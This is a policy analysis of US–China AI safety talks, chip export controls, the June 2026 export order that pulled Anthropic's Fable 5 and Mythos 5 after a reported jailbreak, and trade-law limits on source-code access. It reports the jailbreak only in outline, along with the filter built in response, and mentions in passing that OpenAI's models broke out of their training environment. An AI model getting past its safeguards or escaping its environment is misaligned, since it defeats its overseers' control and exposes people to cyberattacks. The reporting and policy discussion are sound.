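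The timing probably had more to do with American politics than with the summit. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted four days earlier that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Members of Congress were also pressing for tougher controls. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and told Commerce to issue it. Treasury Secretary Bessent was therefore in charge of the safety talks with China while his department was tightening the chip controls.

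Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes a television interview in which Bessent described their understanding on military AI. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first promise is much broader, and would prevent an air-defence system from firing at an incoming missile by itself, which the second would allow. The understanding goes further than McGuire expected because it extends beyond nuclear weapons, but it is loosely worded.

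Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held the session planned for November. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By early December there was no public report of a separate session. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, although the leaders did not define their terms and their conversation is a poor substitute for specialists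 comparing tests. It is also possible that experts from the two sides met privately.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies, where they are expected to discuss trade. The two governments have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, and their truce expires on 10 January 2027. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce, while a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne treated its future as something to be decided in Miami. The G20 is unlikely to adopt rules on AI, because the United States has asked it not to govern the technology, according to Stan. If the truce lapses, the following months will show whether the AI dialogue can continue without the trade talks in which it has taken place.

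### Whether to offer chips for safety

Americans who want safety talks with China disagree about what to do with the chip controls, and also about what the talks are for.

| | Chip controls | Main purpose of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| Mallaby | Keep them for now, but consider loosening them for a deal | Government review of powerful models, and an end to their open release |
| McGuire | Tighten them and refuse to discuss them | Prepare for binding limits once China is further behind |
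| Sheehan | Do not bargain over them | Improve safety work in each country and knowledge of the other's |
| Singer | Do not ease them in return for safety promises | Share methods of testing for extreme risks |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Discuss them elsewhere, if at all | Hold regular technical exchanges on a short list of risks |

In an interview with The Wire China, Mallaby says criminals and terrorists are certain to misuse open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, once the models are powerful enough. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones, so a safety regime without China would leave the danger in place. He believes Beijing shares the concern, since it does not want criminals using AI and is used to regulating the internet. He also thinks the chip controls achieve little, because China is only about six months behind. He calls loosening them to secure an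 agreement "a trade worth considering", but he would not give them up without one.

His evidence of Chinese concern comes from about 30 conversations during an eight-day book tour. People he met raised AI safety without prompting, contrary to what former Biden officials had told him to expect. But his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little desire to do anything except accelerate. The conversations show that some educated Chinese people worry about AI safety, but they are weak evidence of what Beijing would sign.

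Mallaby's interviewer raises the more basic objection that the United States need not offer China anything to restrict its most dangerous models if China will do so for its own reasons. Mallaby agrees that China is likely to restrict them at home, but he worries that it might still let companies release them abroad, where they would harm others. The United States would then be offering concessions in return for China stopping exports of dangerous models, since it has no reason to reward safety measures that Beijing wants anyway.

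McGuire accepts that both countries want to keep bioweapons from terrorists, but argues that the Chinese government cares more about catching up and that an agreement signed now would be impossible to verify. He says China depends on American computing power and in 2026 will produce only about 2 per cent as much computing power as American companies. He estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to between eighteen and twenty-four months. In his view, China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both countries, and would comply because the United States could use its better models to detect violations.

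The last step in McGuire's argument is the weakest. Fear of American AI might also lead China to spend more on its own chips, steal more technology or reject any deal that kept it behind, much as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. McGuire also assumes that the United States would still accept limits on its own models once it was two years ahead and had less need of a deal. He notes that Washington and Moscow reached their first substantive nuclear agreements nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but this suggests that a shared scare may do more to bring about a deal than a widening gap. McGuire considers waiting for such a scare too dangerous a policy.

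Sheehan argues that even leading researchers do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so he thinks it matters more that the United States and China both get better at safety work than that they do the same things. A government that promised safety only to get chips would have little reason to keep looking for new dangers. He suggests instead sharing selected methods, even with an adversary, if they add much more to safety than to capability, such as a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

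The talks would also help each side judge how well the other understands the risks. Sheehan would not take Chinese officials' word that they were testing for a particular danger, but he thinks detailed discussion often reveals whether officials have done serious work. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume the other is ignoring safety, and to hurry.

Singer thinks the United States and China have more to discuss than they did in 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has since developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's results resembled his company's. Singer suggests that the two sides could compare ways of organising a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, but should not share specialist biological knowledge that might increase the danger.

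MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to involve no negotiation. They would keep export controls out of it, and they warn the United States against using safety talks to hold back Chinese AI in other ways, such as pressing China to abandon open models. Mallaby, by contrast, makes an end to open release a central part of the deal. Chinese companies would lose something by giving up open models, which they use to win customers around the world, whereas officials can compare testing methods without giving up much. Much of the disagreement about offering China something in return therefore depends on how much each author wants China to do.

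The strength of Sheehan's case against a reluctant partner also depends on what the partner commits to. Reluctance would ruin research into new dangers, because nobody can specify in advance what a good researcher should find. It would matter less for a promise not to publish the weights of models above an agreed level of hacking ability, because outsiders can see whether a company has put a model online for download and can then test it. A reluctant partner might keep such a promise, provided the reward came in instalments that could be stopped.

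### Anthropic's memo and Triolo's reply

In a May 2026 policy memo, Anthropic gave a different reason for tighter controls. According to Domino Theory's summary, Anthropic argues that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their products out and spend less time making them safe, and governments might avoid safety rules "for fear of falling behind". McGuire wants a larger lead to change China's behaviour, while Anthropic would value a lead even if that behaviour stayed the same, because it would give American developers and regulators more time. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit commercially from the controls it recommends.

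The argument works only if developers use the extra time for safety. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and a thorough set of tests takes three months. A company could run the tests and still be five months ahead of China, but if its nearest American competitor were only one month behind, that competitor would overtake it during the tests. Chip controls on China don't reduce this domestic pressure, so the United States would also need rules requiring all its leading developers to wait.

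Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that Anthropic had not explained how deeper safety talks would survive "sharper competitive denial". He also wrote that describing Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes would "make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". Mallaby similarly calls the controls an act of aggression that cannot help the dialogue. Triolo himself is fairly hopeful about the talks. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he thinks the governments could define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biosecurity, which would require more trust than exchanging best practices.

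### How large the American lead is

In May 2026, McGuire put the lead at eight months and Mallaby put it at six. Despite these similar estimates, Mallaby concludes that the controls have failed and that the US would lose little by trading them away, while McGuire concludes that they are leaking and that the government should close the gaps.

They disagree mainly about the future. Mallaby reports McGuire's view that the lack of chips will hurt China more as models need more computing power, and that copying will become harder if American companies restrict access to their best models. On McGuire's account, the gap is small today because Chinese companies have rented and smuggled chips and copied American models. The rule of 16 November closes part of the rental route, so if he is right, the gap should widen during 2027. This is an imperfect test, because an American discovery could also widen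 the gap, and Chinese researchers could narrow it by finding ways to use fewer chips.

A lead in released models is also different from a lead in chipmaking. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. A country can be years behind in making chips but only months behind in using them if it can get them elsewhere. The chipmaking gap matters more for a bargain because it determines how long China will need something the United States can withhold.

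### Weak demand for the H200

In the same interview, Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, still the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. If China would rather go without the chips on offer than make safety commitments, the chips cannot work as a side payment, as in the two-issue bargaining example. McGuire's strategy also depends on Chinese demand, because withholding chips puts no pressure on a country that does not want them.

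The weak demand may have had other causes. Licences come with checks on customers and uses that a Chinese company may dislike. Until November, a company could also rent better chips in Malaysia, which made the H200 less attractive. Beijing may have discouraged purchases to protect its own chipmakers, or buyers may have hoped that Washington would soon offer something better. Bessent also had reason to play down the sales, since the administration faced criticism for being too soft on chips.

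If H200 orders were low because of rented chips, they should rise as the new rule takes effect. If China is determined to be self-sufficient, orders should stay low, and offering even a more advanced chip might gain little on safety. In either case, low demand for a second-tier chip does not show that China would turn down the best ones. McGuire says that Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called export controls the biggest constraint on their AI development.

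### Talks that survived tighter controls

The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip controls, and it produced an understanding. This counts against the claim that pressure on chips makes any cooperation on AI impossible. Triolo makes the weaker claim that pressure makes technical dialogue harder. The meeting doesn't settle that, because nobody can observe what the two sides would have agreed without the new rule. They might have defined an incident, or held a full technical session in November.

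The meeting also came too early to show the rule's effect. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the rule took effect immediately, while Stan writes that it would take effect once published in the Federal Register. By Stan's account, data centres that already served Chinese customers had a further 90 days to get a licence. Most of the effect on China would therefore come in February 2027 or later. Xi also had reasons unrelated to AI to keep the meeting friendly, since he was hosting a major regional summit and wanted the trade truce to hold.

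One such meeting is weak evidence about whether tighter controls damage safety talks. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on that question. The chance of an agreement as modest as the one in Shenzhen might be 90 per cent if controls do no damage, and still 70 per cent if they do, because it required so little of either side. After Shenzhen, the observer should raise the probability that controls do no damage from 50 per cent to about 56 per cent, or 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7). The inputs are guesses, but any pair of similar figures gives a similarly small change.

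The longer record can even support the opposite conclusion, that looser controls help talks. In 2024 the controls were strict and the Geneva talks failed. In January 2026 the United States loosened its policy on the H200, and within nine months the two governments had a dialogue and an incident channel. But by then Mythos had appeared, the American president had changed, and both countries wanted to preserve their trade truce. Any of these could have led the two governments to resume talks.

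What the specialists do over the next year would be better evidence. Triolo's worry will look weaker if they meet regularly, compare tests in detail and use the incident channel when something goes wrong. It will look stronger if the technical meetings lapse while the leaders keep exchanging friendly phrases, though a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs could also cause a lapse.

### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 Lawfare article, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a different use of chips. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology under safeguards. Under O'Keefe's plan, the United States and its allies would form a coalition. Its members would commit to regulating advanced AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI with one another, and preventing countries outside the coalition from undermining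 these efforts, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

This is participation linkage, in which access to chips depends on joining and following the rules. It avoids some of the problems of a bargain with Beijing. The coalition could start with countries that already trust one another and together control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. Members would all follow the same kind of rules, so joining would not look like yielding to a rival's private demand. Members would also lose access if they stopped complying.

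The scheme gives countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, which want chips but cannot make the best ones, a reason to join. Its benefit to China is less clear. China would have to accept safety rules written largely by its competitors if it joined. If it stayed out, the coalition would amount to export controls on China with more countries taking part. China could then keep releasing open models, which is the danger that worries Mallaby most. The coalition could slow this by limiting China's computing power, but only if McGuire is right that chips are a lasting constraint.

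American policy already sets conditions on access to chips, but it does not require countries to test their AI models. The November rule requires data centres abroad to identify their users, and the Commerce Department has said it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion. American companies are exempt from the licences for the five countries if they file reports, whatever their safety practices. To turn these controls into Chips for Peace, Washington would have to add safety standards to the licences and apply the same standards to its own companies, which would be hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to strong regulation.

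## Export-control law used to govern AI models

Chip controls affect AI models indirectly, by limiting the computing power that foreign developers can buy or rent. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export-control law to two finished models, and their developer withdrew them worldwide the same day. This was a kind of nesting, because officials made a safety decision under a regime built to keep technology from foreign adversaries. They could act quickly because the law already existed, but it required them to treat a dangerous model as a problem of foreign access.

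### How an export order can reach an online model

An American export order must involve an item that the rules cover, a foreign recipient and a licence requirement. The rules cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use such items. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign.

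Most licence requirements come from published lists. The Commerce Department can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a requirement immediately and without public consultation. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters about products bound for China.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares several ways an AI model could count as a controlled item. The weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model, fit the law best, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But the weights of an online model stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them would affect the developer's foreign employees and not its customers. A control on outputs might cover an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon. A control on access would cover every foreign user, including those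 with harmless requests, such as help with a recipe.

The legal case for controlling remote access is the weakest. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

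The department could reply that access can amount to a transfer of technology, since a rival can use it to distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply would probably fail. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation also takes a very large number of queries, so a company could limit heavy users without blocking all foreign users.

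### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, who used it to find and repair flaws in software. Researchers at Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

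On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it cut off access for all users.

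Accounts of what happened next differ, mainly because the two models returned at different times and to different users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the clearest chronology.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Withdrawn from all users | Withdrawn from all users |
| 26 June | Still withdrawn | Cleared for listed American organisations |
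| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Restored to approved American organisations, with talks on adding others |

Lutnick's letter of 26 June waived the licence for organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the annex named more than 100 organisations. Mythos had never been a public product, so its return did not give the public access. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

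As legal grounds, Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and a rule about items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That rule names particular countries, but his order covered foreigners everywhere, including Canadians working for Anthropic in the United States. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had settled the question.

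### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, publicly defended the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could turn Fable into a working cyberweapon, and that officials used export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Lutnick's letter did not describe the evidence but identified the feared users as foreign military-intelligence services, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

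Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reports that he placed responsibility for assessing models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. In later tests, the company found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that American officials could not withdraw, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

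Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and the government has not published the assessment that might refute it. Even if the company was right about the report, officials could reasonably fear what a better jailbreak would expose. Anthropic says that Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards separate Fable from Mythos. Some critics suspected a vendetta. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points to Anthropic's long dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. Without published criteria, outsiders can't easily tell whether officials overreacted in good faith or meant to punish the company.

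The order did lead to safety work. Within eighteen days, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most powerful models and quicker reports of serious jailbreaks. Some of this built on existing cooperation and might have happened anyway. But the safety work came far faster than the changes to trade law in the medicines dispute.

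### Voluntary access and the release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, Donald Trump had signed an executive order that set up a less strict procedure. Under the order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency is to use a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

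The relevant section states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), an official on the National Economic Council had pushed for that clause, while Sacks secured the 30-day limit and kept the scheme voluntary although others wanted it to be compulsory.

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. About 20 government-approved organisations received it, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". By 8 July, the administration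 had cleared a broad release.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis published by Lawfare in October, calls these arrangements a de facto licensing system. Under ordinary licensing, every company needs permission before it sells a product, the standard is public, and a company that fails can appeal. None of this was true in June. Fable had already been available for three days when the order arrived, which makes the episode closer to a product recall. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 without any order.

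Even so, officials have described their role in terms that sound like licensing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the voluntary route. When the controls ended, Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Companies that have seen a competitor suddenly lose its best products will probably treat a government request as a requirement.

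The complaint comes from both the left and the right. Conner also made it in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, calls the Fable directive the preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar view.

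Two models in one summer are a small sample, and a permanent system might work differently. For now, developers face much of the pressure of licensing without a public standard to design their tests around. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

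Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Because foreign governments count as foreign persons under the export rules, the institute would have needed a licence to continue testing after 12 June. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* urges Washington to conduct safety reviews with its allies through the network of safety institutes, instead of surprising them.

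### Legal force and weak safeguards

Kessler confirmed that other departments did not review the June order, because an "is informed" letter does not need such a review. An ordinary licence application normally also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the general law that companies use to challenge federal agencies. A court can still hear claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it has little room to review whether they judged the danger sensibly.

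Keeping the jailbreak method secret was reasonable because attackers could have used it, but officials could still have publicly described the kind of danger and the conditions for lifting the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that public guidance would also have let other developers know whether their models faced similar restrictions.

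The order also restricted access by nationality rather than by the danger a person posed. Even if Anthropic had been able to check every user's passport, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic would have lost the access needed to repair the model's safeguards. After two weeks, Lutnick exempted the company's foreign employees, but only for Mythos.

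Domestic users lost access in June only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. If developers build these controls, a future order could leave a dangerous model available to all citizens and permanent residents in the United States.

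### China's draft control list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, even though the list is not final.

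The draft differs from the American order most clearly in its treatment of online access.

| How a foreigner gets the model | American order and general export rules | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | Exempt |
| From a copy that the developer deploys abroad | Licence needed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | Licence needed for restricted models |
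| From weights already published | Generally outside the rules | Exempt |
| From a new open-source release | Probably outside the rules once published | Simplified licensing |

The Chinese draft gives companies more warning than the American letter did, because it is a public list that applies to every exporter. But its exemptions leave large safety gaps. A foreign criminal could use a restricted Chinese model through an app, provided the model stayed on servers in China. The exemptions are consistent with a government that mainly wants to keep valuable technology at home while its companies keep winning customers abroad.

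The draft could still help with Mallaby's worry that Chinese companies will release dangerous models abroad. A licensing procedure for open-source exports would give Beijing the legal means to stop such a release. Beijing might not use it that way, and a simplified procedure suggests that officials expect to approve most applications.

### Open-weight models

Export controls are least useful once a developer has published a model's weights. American rules generally exclude published software, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control at publication. It argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain. Before publication, for instance, a known company holds the weights on a few servers.

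Restricting open models could make AI less safe. Researchers who have the weights can study how a model works internally, which an online service rarely allows. A hospital or power company can run an open model on its own computers to check its software for flaws without sending sensitive code to anyone. And if the United States restricted its own open models, foreign users could turn to Chinese ones. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly argues that American release limits in general would probably slow innovation and help Chinese competitors.

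The counterargument is that publication cannot be undone. After 12 June, Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours, added a filter and released it again. The developer of an open model could not withdraw or filter copies that people had already downloaded, and users with modest skills can often train away a model's refusals. Researchers could get much of what they need through supervised access to the weights, although the developer would then choose who got access.

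An open release adds little danger if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, and the benefits to researchers and defenders then probably outweigh it. But if a model gave ordinary people the ability to make a biological weapon, a single misuse could do more harm than all the research did good. A sensible rule would therefore require tests for dangerous abilities before a model is published, wherever its developer is based. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) similarly calls for mandatory safety tests for Chinese models on the same terms as any others.

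American free-speech law may complicate export controls on AI models. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech, and restraints on speech before publication face especially strict limits. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing scheme from the start, whatever the courts eventually decide.

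### The 2013 rules on intrusion software

Governments had already tried to serve several aims at once by controlling exports of software. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which does not include China, agree on common lists of arms and dual-use technology and enforce them through national law. In December 2013, the 41 members at the time added tools connected with "intrusion software", programs that get past a device's defences to take data or change how the device runs. They acted partly for human-rights reasons, after activists and journalists had exposed European companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments.

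The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The control on technology alarmed security researchers, who often have to write a program that exploits a flaw to prove that the flaw is serious. Sending that program's details to a software company abroad might now require a licence. The Commerce Department received nearly 300 comments on its 2015 draft of the American rules, many of which warned of this effect. The same year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its support for a hacking contest in Tokyo, at which researchers disclose flaws to phone makers, because licences were difficult to get.

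In December 2017, Wassenaar members exempted technology from export controls when people exchange it to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. The American version of the controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after members first agreed to them.

The human-rights results were mixed. In 2016, Italy used its controls to revoke the general export licence of Hacking Team, which was notorious for selling spyware to repressive governments. Israel, which is outside the arrangement but largely follows its lists, licensed foreign sales of Pegasus, spyware that investigators later found on journalists' phones. Export controls let both governments refuse a sale but did not make them put human rights ahead of diplomacy or commerce.

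AI models pose the same problem as intrusion software, because the skill used to find a flaw can help repair or exploit it. An export rule for models could exempt defensive work from the start. Lutnick's waiver did something similar for more than 100 organisations, but only American ones, even though attackers can reach American networks through flaws in foreign software.

### Safety aims inside and outside export law

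Export law suits dangers that arise because a particular foreigner obtains something. The clearest example is keeping the weights of a powerful model from a hostile intelligence service. The item can be defined, the developer knows where the copies are, and the risk comes from who receives them. The law can also stop a hosted service in an emergency, as happened in June, at least until a court decides whether online access is an export.

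Export-control law is a poor tool against loss of control over AI. When OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment in July 2026, the harm did not depend on an export. A model that a company uses only internally, with American staff, may never trigger a licence requirement, however dangerous it is. The executive order's voluntary scheme does not fill this gap, because its benchmark covers cyber capabilities but not biological weapons or the ability to evade human control.

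Using export law for safety may also discourage people from reporting problems. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, and the model was off the market within days. A company that finds another jailbreak, especially in its own product or a partner's, has a reason to describe it as minor or not report it. Anthropic has proposed an industry scale that would rate a jailbreak by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. If officials tied their response to such a scale, a company could report a small flaw without risking a worldwide withdrawal.

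Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is public, fair and based on technical evidence. Members of Congress have introduced bills on the subject, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. A domestic law could cover American users and models still inside the laboratory, and let officials share test results with allied institutes. The June order may have made such a law more likely by showing how arbitrary the alternative can be, but it may also have made one seem less urgent, since the administration now knows it can remove a model from the market with a letter.

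## AI rules inside trade agreements and trade disputes

The order of 12 June stopped two particular models. A government that writes general safety rules for foreign AI has to consider trade law, because several trade agreements limit what regulators may ask a software company to reveal, and WTO rules apply to safety tests for imports. A trading partner can also threaten tariffs to get the rules loosened.

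### Clauses on source code

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, restricts governments' access to source code, the text that programmers write and computers carry out. Article 19.16, in the Government of Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, bars members from requiring "transfer of, or access to, a source code" as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software that belongs to a company from another member. The same protection covers an algorithm expressed in the code.

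The clause was not written with AI safety in mind. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact-finding investigation* explains that some countries required access to source code as a condition of doing business, and that American trade officials saw this as part of a wider problem of forced technology transfer in China.

The article's second paragraph makes an exception that lets a regulator or court require a company to hand over code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. Whether this permits a safety audit before a model's release depends mostly on how "specific" is interpreted.

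Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, reads the exception narrowly in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025). It argues that regulators can see the code only after opening an investigation, by which time the harm has usually happened, and that they may need the code to find grounds for investigating. It adds that the clause limits independent audits. In Canada, Monitor's *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab* similarly warns that the clause could impede efforts to regulate AI.

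On a broader reading, a regulator that examines one named model before release is conducting a specific examination. This seems the better reading for a single model, because the text lists "inspection" and "examination" separately from "investigation" and does not require any harm to have occurred. The exception is harder to apply to a rule that every developer must file its code before selling anything, since that is close to what the first paragraph forbids.

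Supporters of the clause emphasize what it protects. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes it as a safeguard against forced disclosure of intellectual property. *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA*, from the software lobby BSA, calls the digital rules a cornerstone of American economic and national security strategy. There is also some support for their case on safety grounds, because each additional copy of a developer's code gives spies another chance to steal it.

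The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, has a similar clause. Article 14.17, reproduced in *Chapter 14 Electronic Commerce*, covers only mass-market software, excludes software for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms. But it lacks the USMCA's exception for regulators. It does let a government require changes to code that breaks its laws, so a regulator could order a company to change code that the regulator has no right to read.

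| What a safety inspector asks for | USMCA | CPTPP |
|---|---|---|
| To question the finished model | Allowed | Allowed |
| The model's weights | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Training code for one named model | Allowed on the broader reading | Barred for mass-market software, unless a general exception applies |
| Code for an outside auditor | Doubtful, because the exception names only regulators and courts | Barred for mass-market software, unless a general exception applies |
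| Code from every developer before any sale | Probably barred, unless a general exception applies | Barred for mass-market software, unless a general exception applies |

Most tests for dangerous capabilities fall in the first row. Testers put questions to a finished model and measure what it can do, which requires no source code. An inspector would more likely need the code to check how a developer had trained a model or whether its safety filters worked as described.

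Neither clause mentions weights. Weights are produced by training rather than written by a programmer, so they probably count as neither source code nor an algorithm expressed in it. A regulator might therefore be free to demand a model's weights, its most valuable part, but not the code that produced them. Companies may try to close this gap. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible results of the current USMCA review, but ICPA had found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in any published government text.

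The clauses restrict some governments more than others because each protects only software from other member countries. The US government can therefore demand code from an American developer, but the Canadian government cannot. Since American companies build many of the leading models, the USMCA mostly limits the countries that import them. Both agreements exempt government purchasing, however, so a ministry that buys an AI system can require access to its code in the contract.

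### The American reversal and the WTO agreement

In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for proposed rules on source code, cross-border data and the location of computers in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce. The Biden administration said it wanted to leave room for debates at home about regulating technology companies. The text that negotiators settled on in July 2024 contains no source-code rule.

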